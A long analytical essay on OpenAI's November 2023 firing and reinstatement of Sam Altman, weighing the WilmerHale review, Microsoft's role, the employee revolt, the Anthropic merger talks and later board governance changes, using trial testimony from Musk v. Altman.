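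By OpenAI's account, WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. They spoke to former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. Sutskever testified that they had interviewed him, and Taylor and Summers later wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given "ample input". WilmerHale therefore heard from Altman's main accusers on the board. It examined the issues the old board already knew about and others that its lawyers identified.

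OpenAI did not publish a full report. Its announcement says that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" but does not mention a written report. If the lawyers wrote one, OpenAI could still release it. If they reported only orally, outsiders have no text to check the summary against, and directors who joined later have to rely on what Taylor and Summers understood from the briefings.

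The Special Committee released the summary, so each statement that "WilmerHale found" something is a client's account of its lawyers' conclusions. The committee is unlikely to have misstated those conclusions outright, because a law firm would probably object, but it could choose what to leave out. The largest gap, which Fortune (2024) pointed out immediately, is that the summary did not explain why the board had lost trust in Altman.

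Musk's lawsuit might have filled that gap, but Musk asked the court to exclude the review. His lawyers called the evidence hearsay and unfairly prejudicial, and objected to "selective privilege disclosures". Privilege normally lets a client keep its lawyers' advice secret, so they were presumably objecting that OpenAI wanted to use WilmerHale's favourable conclusions without revealing the basis for them.

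Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed with Musk in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results. She was concerned that the jury would have to sit through a "mini-trial on the investigation itself", and she made no finding about the investigation's quality. The ruling removed the best opportunity so far to test WilmerHale's conclusions by cross-examination.

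### What the summary establishes

In their announcement of 17 November, the directors accused Altman of a lack of candor that hindered their oversight. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The lawyers therefore found that the directors had given their real reason, but did not find, at least in the published text, that the accusation was true.

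The conclusion still helps the former directors. If they had fired Altman over a personal grudge and used candor as a pretext, the announcement would not have accurately described their reasons.

The lawyers also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's deposition supports this, as he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. This suggests that the directors acted in good faith but misjudged how employees would react.

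WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or an opportunity for Altman to address the board's concerns. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, agreed that the process was rushed. The directors had therefore not tested the accusations against Altman properly, though this does not make the accusations false.

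WilmerHale had three months, yet the summary contains no conclusion about any particular allegation, including whether Altman told the board that he owned the Startup Fund and whether he misreported the safety approvals for GPT-4. The committee may have had good reasons for leaving these matters out, such as protecting employees who had spoken to the lawyers or avoiding a defamation claim. As a result, though, the review adds almost nothing to the public evidence on the individual episodes.

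In the most disputed sentence, WilmerHale found that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and also that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Japan Times (2024) reported that the review had "cleared" Altman of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his firing. That paraphrase is defensible, but many readers would remember only the word "cleared".

Misconduct can justify firing a chief executive without requiring it. Delaware law gives directors wide freedom over whom they employ, and a board that caught its chief executive in a lie could reasonably keep him on with a warning if it thought the company needed him. Many of the accusations against Altman could therefore be true even if WilmerHale was right that his conduct did not mandate removal.

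Some readers have concluded the opposite, that WilmerHale cannot have found that Altman lied, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal. This inference is somewhat persuasive for the most serious charges, since a law firm would probably hesitate to call dismissal optional after finding a deliberate lie about a safety review. It is much less persuasive for omissions and half-truths. The committee also did not explain what standard the lawyers used.

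The Special Committee and the board, not WilmerHale, expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the three who had voted to fire Altman in November. Taylor called their conclusion unanimous. D'Angelo's agreement gives it some credibility, since he had heard the original case against Altman and could have objected. But he had already accepted Altman's return, and reopening the question would have risked another staff revolt.

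Altman's defenders and critics can both quote the review accurately. His defenders can cite the finding that removal was not mandatory and the criticism of the directors' haste, while his critics can cite the findings that the directors gave their real reasons and had the right to act on them.

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that because OpenAI had not claimed the breakdown in trust existed only in the directors' imagination, "we can safely conclude" that Altman's actions had contributed to it. He is probably right, because OpenAI would have had good reason to publish a full exoneration if it had received one. But "safely" is too strong, because the directors could have lost trust in Altman over reports that were partly wrong, and a full inquiry might have revealed the errors.

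### How independent was the review?

Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. If the review had found that he had to go, that would have undone the agreement and perhaps set off the walkout it had averted. No evidence has emerged that they told WilmerHale what to conclude, but they had good reason to hope for a conclusion that let Altman stay.

They also had some claim to independence, because they were outsiders whom the old board had asked to serve. They hired an outside firm, and the summary they released included conclusions Altman probably didn't welcome. If they had wanted only to vindicate him, they could have left out the finding that the November announcement was accurate.

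OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever at his deposition whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. "No," he said, then added, "Nothing to my knowledge." OpenAI can fairly cite this answer, because Sutskever had voted against Altman and might have been expected to complain. But he remembered only that the committee had hired a law firm, not which one. When Eddy asked whether he had reason to question the investigation's integrity, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures", and he agreed that he could not judge it either way.

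The selection of the new board raises a further difficulty. In November 2023 Altman exchanged texts with Microsoft executives about possible directors. The thread was already in the court records with the candidates' names blacked out, and most of the names came out at the trial. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's Kevin Scott had answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had sought his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. One person Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board on the day OpenAI announced the review's completion.

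The texts show Altman discussing who should sit on a board that would have to judge his own conduct, so the new board was not formed independently of him. They do not show that he controlled the choice of Taylor or Summers, or that either man owed him anything. A company may also sensibly consult its largest investor about new directors, and Desmond-Hellmann arrived too late to oversee the review.

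The summary is therefore most persuasive where it supports the old directors, because its publishers had least reason to do so. The finding on safety needs more care, because a company that sells AI would much rather the dispute had been about trust than about dangerous products. However, Toner had given much the same account three months earlier, when she had no reason to help OpenAI's sales.

### The explanations from Microsoft

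Two of Microsoft's most senior executives thought the real causes were more personal. At 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November 2023, Scott wrote to the spokesman Frank Shaw, with Nadella and other executives also addressed or copied in. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the opening of the message, which became public through *Musk v. Altman*. Scott offered "our best understanding of what was going on". He thought Sutskever and Altman had been "increasingly at odds" about several matters.

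Scott was partly right. Sutskever later confirmed in testimony that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and he complained in his memo that Altman had undermined him in his dealings with the researcher Jakub Pachocki. The board also needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman.

But Sutskever's quarrel with Altman does not explain why the other three directors voted the same way. They did not work for Altman or compete with colleagues for his favour. Toner did have a grievance, because she believed Altman had lied to force her off the board, but that was also a complaint about candor. No comparable personal dispute with McCauley or D'Angelo has come to light. Scott was writing less than two days after the dismissal and had not taken part in the directors' discussions, so he was right to use the cautious phrase "best understanding".

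Nadella told the jury on 11 May 2026 that he had not known about the firing in advance and thought a director should have contacted Microsoft as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports. After the firing, he asked the directors what they meant by "not consistently candid". Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes CNBC's report of his testimony that the phrase "just didn't sort of suffice". He wanted to know about the incidents behind it, but the directors gave him no details.

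Nadella told the jury he had assumed that "some jealousies or communications or what have you" lay behind the firing, according to The American Bazaar. The wording shows he was guessing. He had asked for an explanation, received none, and assumed a motive common in office disputes. He did not name anyone who was jealous or describe any jealous act.

Nadella's testimony is much better evidence of how the directors handled their decision. He knew firsthand that they had refused to explain themselves, and Altman and Murati described similar refusals. He called the episode "amateur city," and WilmerHale made some of the same criticisms in more measured language. The directors may have been protecting Murati as a source, as Hagey reported, but they could have described an episode that did not depend on her, such as the launch of ChatGPT.

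Scott and Nadella may not be independent witnesses to the directors' motives. Nadella received Scott's email on the third day of the crisis, and it may have influenced his later talk of jealousies. Both men also had an interest in Altman's return. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI. If the dismissal was a personal quarrel, Microsoft had only helped a partner recover from a mistake. Its support for Altman would look worse if the directors had acted to protect a charity's mission, especially in a trial where Musk accused Microsoft of helping to betray that mission.

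WilmerHale's conclusion about the November announcement is also evidence against jealousy as the main cause. The firm had interviewed the directors and read far more documents than Scott or Nadella could have seen that weekend, and it found that the stated reasons were the real ones. Personal resentment may well have made some directors more willing to believe the worst of Altman, but that does not mean they invented their concerns.

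### Did the crisis test a safety check?

Several pieces of evidence support the view that the crisis did not test a safety check. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner denied wanting to slow OpenAI down, and Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". There is no known case in which the directors tried to stop a model and Altman released it anyway. On this view, the crisis was a management dispute and does not show what would happen if a board tried to block a dangerous product.

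WilmerHale's finding was about why the directors voted to remove Altman. Taylor and Summers stretched it in May 2024, when they wrote in The Economist that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing him. The directors' motives don't settle whether a safety problem made his removal necessary, since a board might overlook a serious danger or fire a chief executive for an unrelated reason. Taylor and Summers may have heard more in their briefings, but the sentence they quoted from the summary does not support their broader claim.

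The finding about motives is plausible, even though Sutskever's memo contained a section on the GPT-4 Turbo safety review and Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety procedures. The directors could have taken both as evidence that Altman was unreliable without believing any particular model was dangerous. They could then have truthfully told WilmerHale that product safety was not why they fired him.

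Toner had a reason to play down safety in her denial. The investor Vinod Khosla had blamed the crisis on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement that tends to favour caution about advanced AI. But during the five days she had a stronger reason to emphasise safety. A credible warning about a dangerous model would have been the best defence for the directors of a charity, and it might have won over some of the staff. They gave no such warning then or later.

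Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. Toner also said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". In her farewell post, just before she denied wanting to slow the company's work, she wrote, "Our decision was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." Protecting that ability is a broader purpose than settling a management dispute.

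The directors' actions after the firing are weak evidence that a hidden concern about safety led to it. Toner told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was of a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose approach to safety Toner had praised in her paper. But the directors had signed the dismissal on Thursday, and they considered these possibilities on Saturday, in an emergency that, according to WilmerHale, they had not foreseen.

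But McCauley's deposition shows why "managerial" is too narrow. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she grouped the board's concerns under resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She said the directors increasingly doubted that they were meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business, at a time when "the stakes" were "going to get a lot higher". The reporter understood her to mean the stakes for AI safety.

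McCauley gave this account well after the event and may have made the directors' thinking sound more far-sighted than it was. But the directors had already made its main point in the November 2023 announcement, when they tied their complaint about candor to the board's responsibilities, which included the charity's mission.

Marcus's main objection was that Taylor and Summers were attacking a straw man, because the old board had never said that it fired Altman over an immediate safety problem. It had complained about candor, a word that Taylor and Summers never used in their reply. Marcus argued that if directors cannot trust what their chief executive tells them, they cannot do their job when a real danger arises.

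David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer answered that he did not need to know about it to understand a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

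Schizer was a paid witness for Musk, at $1,500 an hour, and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. Some of the facts Molo asked him to assume were also doubtful, since Murati testified that she had made sure the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed the model. But Schizer's reasoning does not depend on whether the review was skipped, because a false statement about whether a model needs review would be a problem for directors even if a colleague caught it in time.

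A few false reports can do a lot of damage. Suppose a company develops 100 features and its safety reviewers approve 80 of them. The chief executive reports those 80 correctly, but tells the directors that 10 of the remaining 20 were also approved. The directors hear of 90 approvals, and one in nine is false. They would have to check all 90 to find the false ones, and part-time directors cannot do that.

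A dispute about candor can therefore bear on safety, but the firing did not test whether the board could stop a product. For that, the directors would have had to order OpenAI to delay or withdraw a model, and Altman would have had to resist. They had at least one possible occasion to give such an order, when Toner discovered that two features of GPT-4 lacked the DSB's approval, but no account of that episode mentions an attempt to hold the features back. We do not know how Altman, the staff or Microsoft would have responded.

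The dismissal did test the board's ability to punish a chief executive for keeping it badly informed. Directors can demand accurate reports about safety, but the demand has little effect if he can ignore it and keep his job. According to WilmerHale, OpenAI's directors had the right to fire Altman and did so because they no longer trusted him, but he was back in his job in less than five days.

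## Why the board reversed its decision

Nobody had the legal power to make OpenAI's directors take Altman back. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) noted during the crisis that the directors had not needed anyone's consent to dismiss him, not even Microsoft's. Removing Altman and Brockman had left a board of four, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides and could have held out.

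The board could not run OpenAI without its staff. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes Altman's return to "an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors". These pressures strengthened each other. Employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and that offer threatened the board only because so many of them seemed ready to accept it.

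### The employees' letter

In their letter, the employees demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. If the board refused, they threatened to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by the two men. Fortune (2023) reported that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed. The Verge Today's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026) puts the number at more than 750, or about 97 per cent.

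Employees could sign the letter without resigning, and once most of a team had signed, refusing was probably more awkward than joining in. More people therefore likely threatened to leave than would have left.

The letter threatened a move to Microsoft, but it also did not show why employees signed it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, signed it to help prevent that move. She later testified for Musk and told the jury she had feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She had understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

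Campbell gave this explanation two and a half years later, after leaving OpenAI, which she thought had neglected safety, so she may have been more enthusiastic about Altman at the time than she remembered. But not everything she said suited Musk. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* notes that she thought his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing. He told the jury that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune reported. He had voted to fire Altman days earlier, and he did not testify that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty. When he signed, the board lost the support of its only remaining member who worked at OpenAI, who was also the only director with the standing to defend the firing to the company's researchers. Murati also signed despite her complaints about Altman. So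 at least three signatories had reasons to sign that did not depend on trusting him, though three people are too few to show how common such reasons were among the other 750.

The employees' reasoning resembles that of depositors in a bank run. Someone who trusts a bank may still withdraw her savings if she expects everyone else to withdraw theirs. An employee with doubts about Altman could sensibly demand his return once she believed that her colleagues would leave without him. Her private doubts did not help the directors, because the company would lose her work even if she left reluctantly.

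Altman and Brockman may have encouraged the revolt. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account was secondhand, so it does not establish what either man said. Employees were also contacting Altman and Brockman. In an email that weekend, Microsoft's Kevin Scott described a "whole horde" of staff who had expressed loyalty to the two men and said they would resign. Altman and Brockman had little need to create that loyalty, but they were free to give employees their version of events while the directors gave almost none.

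### The pending share sale

Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which outside investors buy employees' shares at a set price. One was pending when the board fired Altman. It valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and nearly 800 employees stood to profit from selling shares, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of Keach Hagey's book.

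The dismissal put that money at risk before the employees received it. Suppose an employee planned to sell shares worth $2 million at the agreed price. If the investors withdrew, she would receive nothing for now. If they came back with an offer at half the valuation, she would receive $1 million. She could see that Altman's return was the quickest way to rescue the sale, whatever she thought of his honesty.

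However, the share sale gave employees a stronger reason to sign the letter than to carry out its threat to resign. If they all left, they would hold shares in a company with hardly any staff, and the investors would have little left to buy. On its own, the sale should have made the threat less believable, and the directors could have waited to see whether employees would give up so much money.

Financial interest is therefore a plausible motive for many signatories, but there is no good evidence of how many signed for that reason. Some would have wanted Altman back even without the sale, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss him despite having billions of dollars at stake.

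### Microsoft's offer to hire everyone

Microsoft made the threat to leave much more believable. Texts made public through Musk's lawsuit and reported by GeekWire show how quickly it acted. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella asked Altman to call him and wrote, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening, he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, which Altman acknowledged. Smith wrote that Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

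Altman had an alternative to OpenAI about a day and a half after his dismissal, before nearly all of his colleagues threatened to follow him. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire him and key members of his team. Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's staff.

Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned. That is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. It averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although senior researchers would presumably have received far more than junior staff.

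Microsoft removed employees' main financial reason to stay by promising to replace much of what they would lose, which made a mass departure look possible. The promise may not have covered everything, because GeekWire's description of the estimate mentions unvested equity but not the shares that employees already owned.

In his deposition, Nadella said that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing". He said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's employees to join Microsoft's competitors. That fear was reasonable, since Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined his company (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did, so it had good reason to protect itself.

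Whatever Nadella intended, his offer hurt the board. Fortune wrote that he had "shrewdly forced the board's hand" and that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute. The directors could no longer assume that most employees would stay for lack of a better option. They also could not assume that the technology would end if the staff left, because Microsoft had held a commercial licence to OpenAI's work since 2019.

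Former director Shivon Zilis testified that Nadella described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She took this to mean that Microsoft had complete control, and called it terrifying. Nadella may have been reassuring customers who depended on OpenAI's models. Microsoft did not have complete control, since it had been unable to prevent the dismissal, but he was right that it could carry on without the nonprofit board more easily than the board could without Microsoft.

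### Money and computing power

OpenAI had relied on Microsoft since 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. The $100 million revenue target that Murati complained about in 2022 came partly from this dependence. Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott considered the target necessary to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that OpenAI then expanded its sales operation.

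ChatGPT's success increased OpenAI's need for computers. In early 2023, Altman told Nadella that the service had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. If the board had quarrelled with Microsoft, OpenAI would have had to find another supplier or run a much smaller business.

Microsoft does not seem to have threatened to cut OpenAI off. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports no message in which Nadella or his colleagues told the directors that OpenAI would lose Microsoft's funding or computing power unless Altman returned. Microsoft's executives may have thought a threat unnecessary because the directors already knew how much OpenAI depended on the company.

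This dependence was greatest for a company that sold products to millions of people. Under cross-examination about Microsoft's importance as a supplier, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed large amounts of computing power for commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, the directors could have kept a small research charity going, about the size of OpenAI in 2019. But that charity would have had no say over the models its former employees built at Microsoft, and influence over such models was the main reason for having a nonprofit board in charge.

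Microsoft had more influence than its formal rights gave it. Under an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of a majority of investors, weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. These decisions included distributions to partners, changes to the company's structure, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's list of them does not include the choice of chief executive. The directors could therefore dismiss Altman without Microsoft's approval, but they might have needed it for some of their options after he left.

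### The talks with Anthropic

One possibility was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about this proposal on a call on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, and that the directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever recalled that Anthropic first expressed "excitement". It also raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and the talks ended after what he called an extremely short time.

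Sutskever said that he had been very unhappy about the idea of a merger. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. Toner publicly disputed this after the deposition came out. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her denying that she "made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disagreeing with his claim that the other directors had favoured a merger.

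The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Marketing AI Institute writes that Sutskever said Toner had suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or the reverse. Toner did not deny that the call took place. According to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, she confirmed in her testimony that the directors had discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive, calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

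Sutskever and Toner mainly disagree about how far the directors supported the merger. Sutskever opposed any merger, so he may have mistaken the directors' willingness to listen for approval. Toner has a reason to play down her interest, because a board that tried to hand OpenAI to a competitor would look reckless. Notes of the two calls, or testimony from D'Angelo, would help settle the matter.

The directors' alternative to Anthropic was an unstable OpenAI. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an automated summary of an AOL article, reports Toner's testimony that the whole executive team was threatening to resign. Anthropic could have supplied the experienced leaders and researchers the board badly needed.

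Even so, a merger would probably have failed. Marketing AI Institute suggests that the obstacles involved both companies' agreements with their investors. This is a guess, but it fits the 2019 memo, which listed any merger among the decisions Microsoft could block. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights also covered OpenAI's later restructuring, which suggests they were still in force in 2023. Microsoft would have had little reason to let a competitor's executives take over its most important partner. A merger also would not have stopped OpenAI's employees from following Altman to Microsoft.

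### Toner's remark about the mission

Toner made her best-known remark of the crisis at a meeting between the directors and OpenAI's executives. Sutskever testified that the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He could not remember her exact words, but said they were even more direct than his paraphrase.

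Helen Toner's statement was defensible if taken literally, since a charity that must put its mission first could conceivably serve it better by closing a company than by keeping it open. Sutskever said that he could imagine this being true in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

The remark also made some sense as a bargaining tactic. The executives' threat had force only if the directors feared losing the company. Toner was under other kinds of pressure too. Robison reported that she later accused a company lawyer of using an "intimidation" tactic on her.

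But OpenAI's work would have continued even if the executives had carried out their threat. Most of the researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where they could have kept developing much the same technology under Altman, with no charity controlling them. Directors who cared only about the mission could reasonably regard this as worse than having him back at OpenAI under a new board. Campbell reasoned in much the same way when she signed the letter. OpenAI's founders had tried to protect the board from investors by making it put the mission first, but this was little help when Microsoft, an investor, threatened the mission too by offering to hire the staff.

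Toner's argument was also unlikely to persuade employees. They had spent years building the company, and many had most of their wealth in it. Without an account of what Altman had done, they could not judge whether the situation was serious enough to justify losing the company and that wealth.

### Choosing the new board

By Tuesday 21 November the main question was who would sit on the board after Altman's return. Altman discussed the candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith, though Microsoft had no seat on the board and Nadella had said it did not want one. Nadella answered "No" when Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable.

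Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, and to Bing Gordon, a video-game executive who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. GeekWire reported that he objected because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. These objections made commercial sense, but they had nothing to do with whether either person would make a good director of a charity.

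Microsoft's executives suggested many candidates for the board, including former leaders of Xerox, Airbnb, Disney's television business and LinkedIn. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a safety background. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Campbell later told the jury she was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

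GeekWire described Microsoft's role as "closer to a shadow veto". The published texts show that Altman wanted Microsoft's agreement and that its executives felt free to reject candidates for their own commercial reasons. But the texts cover only Altman's side of the negotiations, and they include no example of a candidate whom the outgoing directors wanted and then gave up because Microsoft objected. Without such an example, we can't conclude that the directors, who had to approve any deal, obeyed Microsoft.

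Summers's appointment is evidence that Microsoft had no veto over new directors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers "so mercurial" and thought he was too risky, since he would help decide Altman's future. Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella had asked to speak to him first, so Microsoft may have had a chance to resolve its doubts. Nobody Microsoft is known to have proposed joined the first three-member board, though Desmond-Hellmann became a director later.

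The board was legally free to ignore Microsoft's opinions, as Nadella testified, but doing so would have been risky while Microsoft was offering jobs to the entire staff. According to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), Microsoft played a key role behind the scenes in Altman's return and in the changes to OpenAI's governance. Microsoft also pushed for the non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

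### What the directors got in return

The directors attached conditions to Altman's return. He came back without his board seat, while D'Angelo kept his, and he had to accept the investigation. Fortune (2023) immediately noted that the investigation made his victory incomplete.

Altman's texts suggest that these terms were real concessions. When Smith warned him about Summers, Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. He probably would not have complained if he had expected the new board to do whatever he wanted.

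The directors could win some concessions because Microsoft and Altman also wanted to avoid a collapse. Microsoft would have had to spend about $25 billion to rebuild a business in which it already owned a large stake. Altman told the jury that he had poured years of his life into OpenAI and "was watching it about to be destroyed", according to Quartz. He could have led the same researchers at Microsoft, but he preferred to return.

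In exchange, the three other directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. They had secured a check on Altman, but they left the investigation to people he had helped to choose. By the evening of 21 November, he was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor in charge of the investigation.

### Poor execution or a weak structure?

The directors made their position worse. They were relying on Murati to run the company but told her about the dismissal only the night before, and they did not consult Microsoft. Sutskever and WilmerHale both criticized the board for rushing.

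The directors then failed to explain why they had fired Altman. On Sunday, after two days of confusion, they issued a statement saying that his "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise him. The passages that The Verge Today quotes contain no example of either. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She already knew much of the case against Altman, so if they could not satisfy her, they were unlikely to persuade employees who had heard none of it.

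A better-prepared board could have found a permanent successor beforehand and made sure that Murati would support the decision. It could have given employees at least one concrete example, such as the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the outside directors. It could also have waited until the share sale was complete, so that the dismissal did not seem to cost employees money. Campbell's testimony suggests that some people signed because they thought OpenAI would fall apart, and a credible plan might have kept them.

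But most of these preparations would have been risky. The directors needed every vote they had, and each person they consulted made it more likely that Altman would find out and stop them. Microsoft or a senior employee might have warned him. Waiting for the share sale would have given him more time to fill the empty board seats with his supporters. Some of the poor execution therefore resulted from the board's weak position, although the directors could still have explained more after they removed Altman.

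According to the structural explanation, better preparation by the directors would not have removed the pressures they faced that weekend. Employees would still have owned valuable shares, Microsoft would still have had the money, the computers and a licence to the technology, and rivals would still have wanted the researchers. TBPN Digest describes Altman's power over the board as influence rather than legal authority, so taking away his title did not remove it. McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018 she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". The structure denied investors a vote, but it could not stop one of them from hiring the staff. Murati's behaviour gives the structural explanation some support, since she wanted Altman back even after hearing the directors' reasons, though by then the revolt had begun.

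The people involved prefer explanations that suit their interests. Toner and McCauley's later case for regulation suggests that no board could have withstood the pressure, which would make their own mistakes matter less. Nadella complained that the board was amateurish, which puts the blame on the directors rather than on Microsoft's offer. These interests don't make either explanation wrong, but they give both sides reason to leave out part of what happened.

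The evidence suggests that the structural explanation better accounts for the final result, and poor execution for how quickly it came. If the directors had explained their reasons clearly and had a committed interim chief executive, they might well have kept some of the 750 people who signed. With the support of even a third of the staff, about 250 people and more than twice as many as OpenAI employed in 2019, they could have bargained for better terms. But better preparation would not have prevented Microsoft from hiring the rest, which it was ready to do by Saturday evening.

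Another board might have won. The employees never had to carry out their threat, and Microsoft never had to spend the $25 billion. A board that dismissed a less popular chief executive, or acted after employees had sold their shares, might have faced a much smaller revolt.

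## What powers later boards gained, and whether they used them

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the legal authority to do it, but they lacked reliable information and could not keep him from returning. Since then OpenAI has added directors, committees and a hotline, and two state attorneys general have attached conditions to its structure. These changes strengthened the board's authority most, improved its information somewhat, and did little to protect its decisions from a revolt by staff or investors.

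### The March 2024 measures

The first changes came on 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review. Three directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman also returned to the board. With Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the board now had seven directors, of whom only Altman worked for OpenAI.

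The larger board made it easier to dismiss Altman. In November 2023, his opponents needed the votes of all four directors other than him and Brockman. If a simple majority was still enough in March 2024, they needed only four of the six directors other than Altman. But Altman also regained a vote on future board appointments.

The other measures mostly concerned information. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, new governance guidelines and extra committees, including one for mission and strategy. The conflict-of-interest policy is directly relevant to the complaint about the Startup Fund, but it works only if the executive declares the interest or someone else knows about it. The hotline could help more, because the 2023 directors had depended on executives being willing to approach them. OpenAI did not say whether hotline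 reports would go straight to directors or to managers first.

### A committee that can stop a release

In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to produce recommendations. OpenAI (2024) listed its members as Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The chief executive was therefore helping to review his own company's safety decisions, and the committee could only advise the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

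The board reorganized the committee that September. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Of the four, only D'Angelo took part in the 2023 dismissal. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

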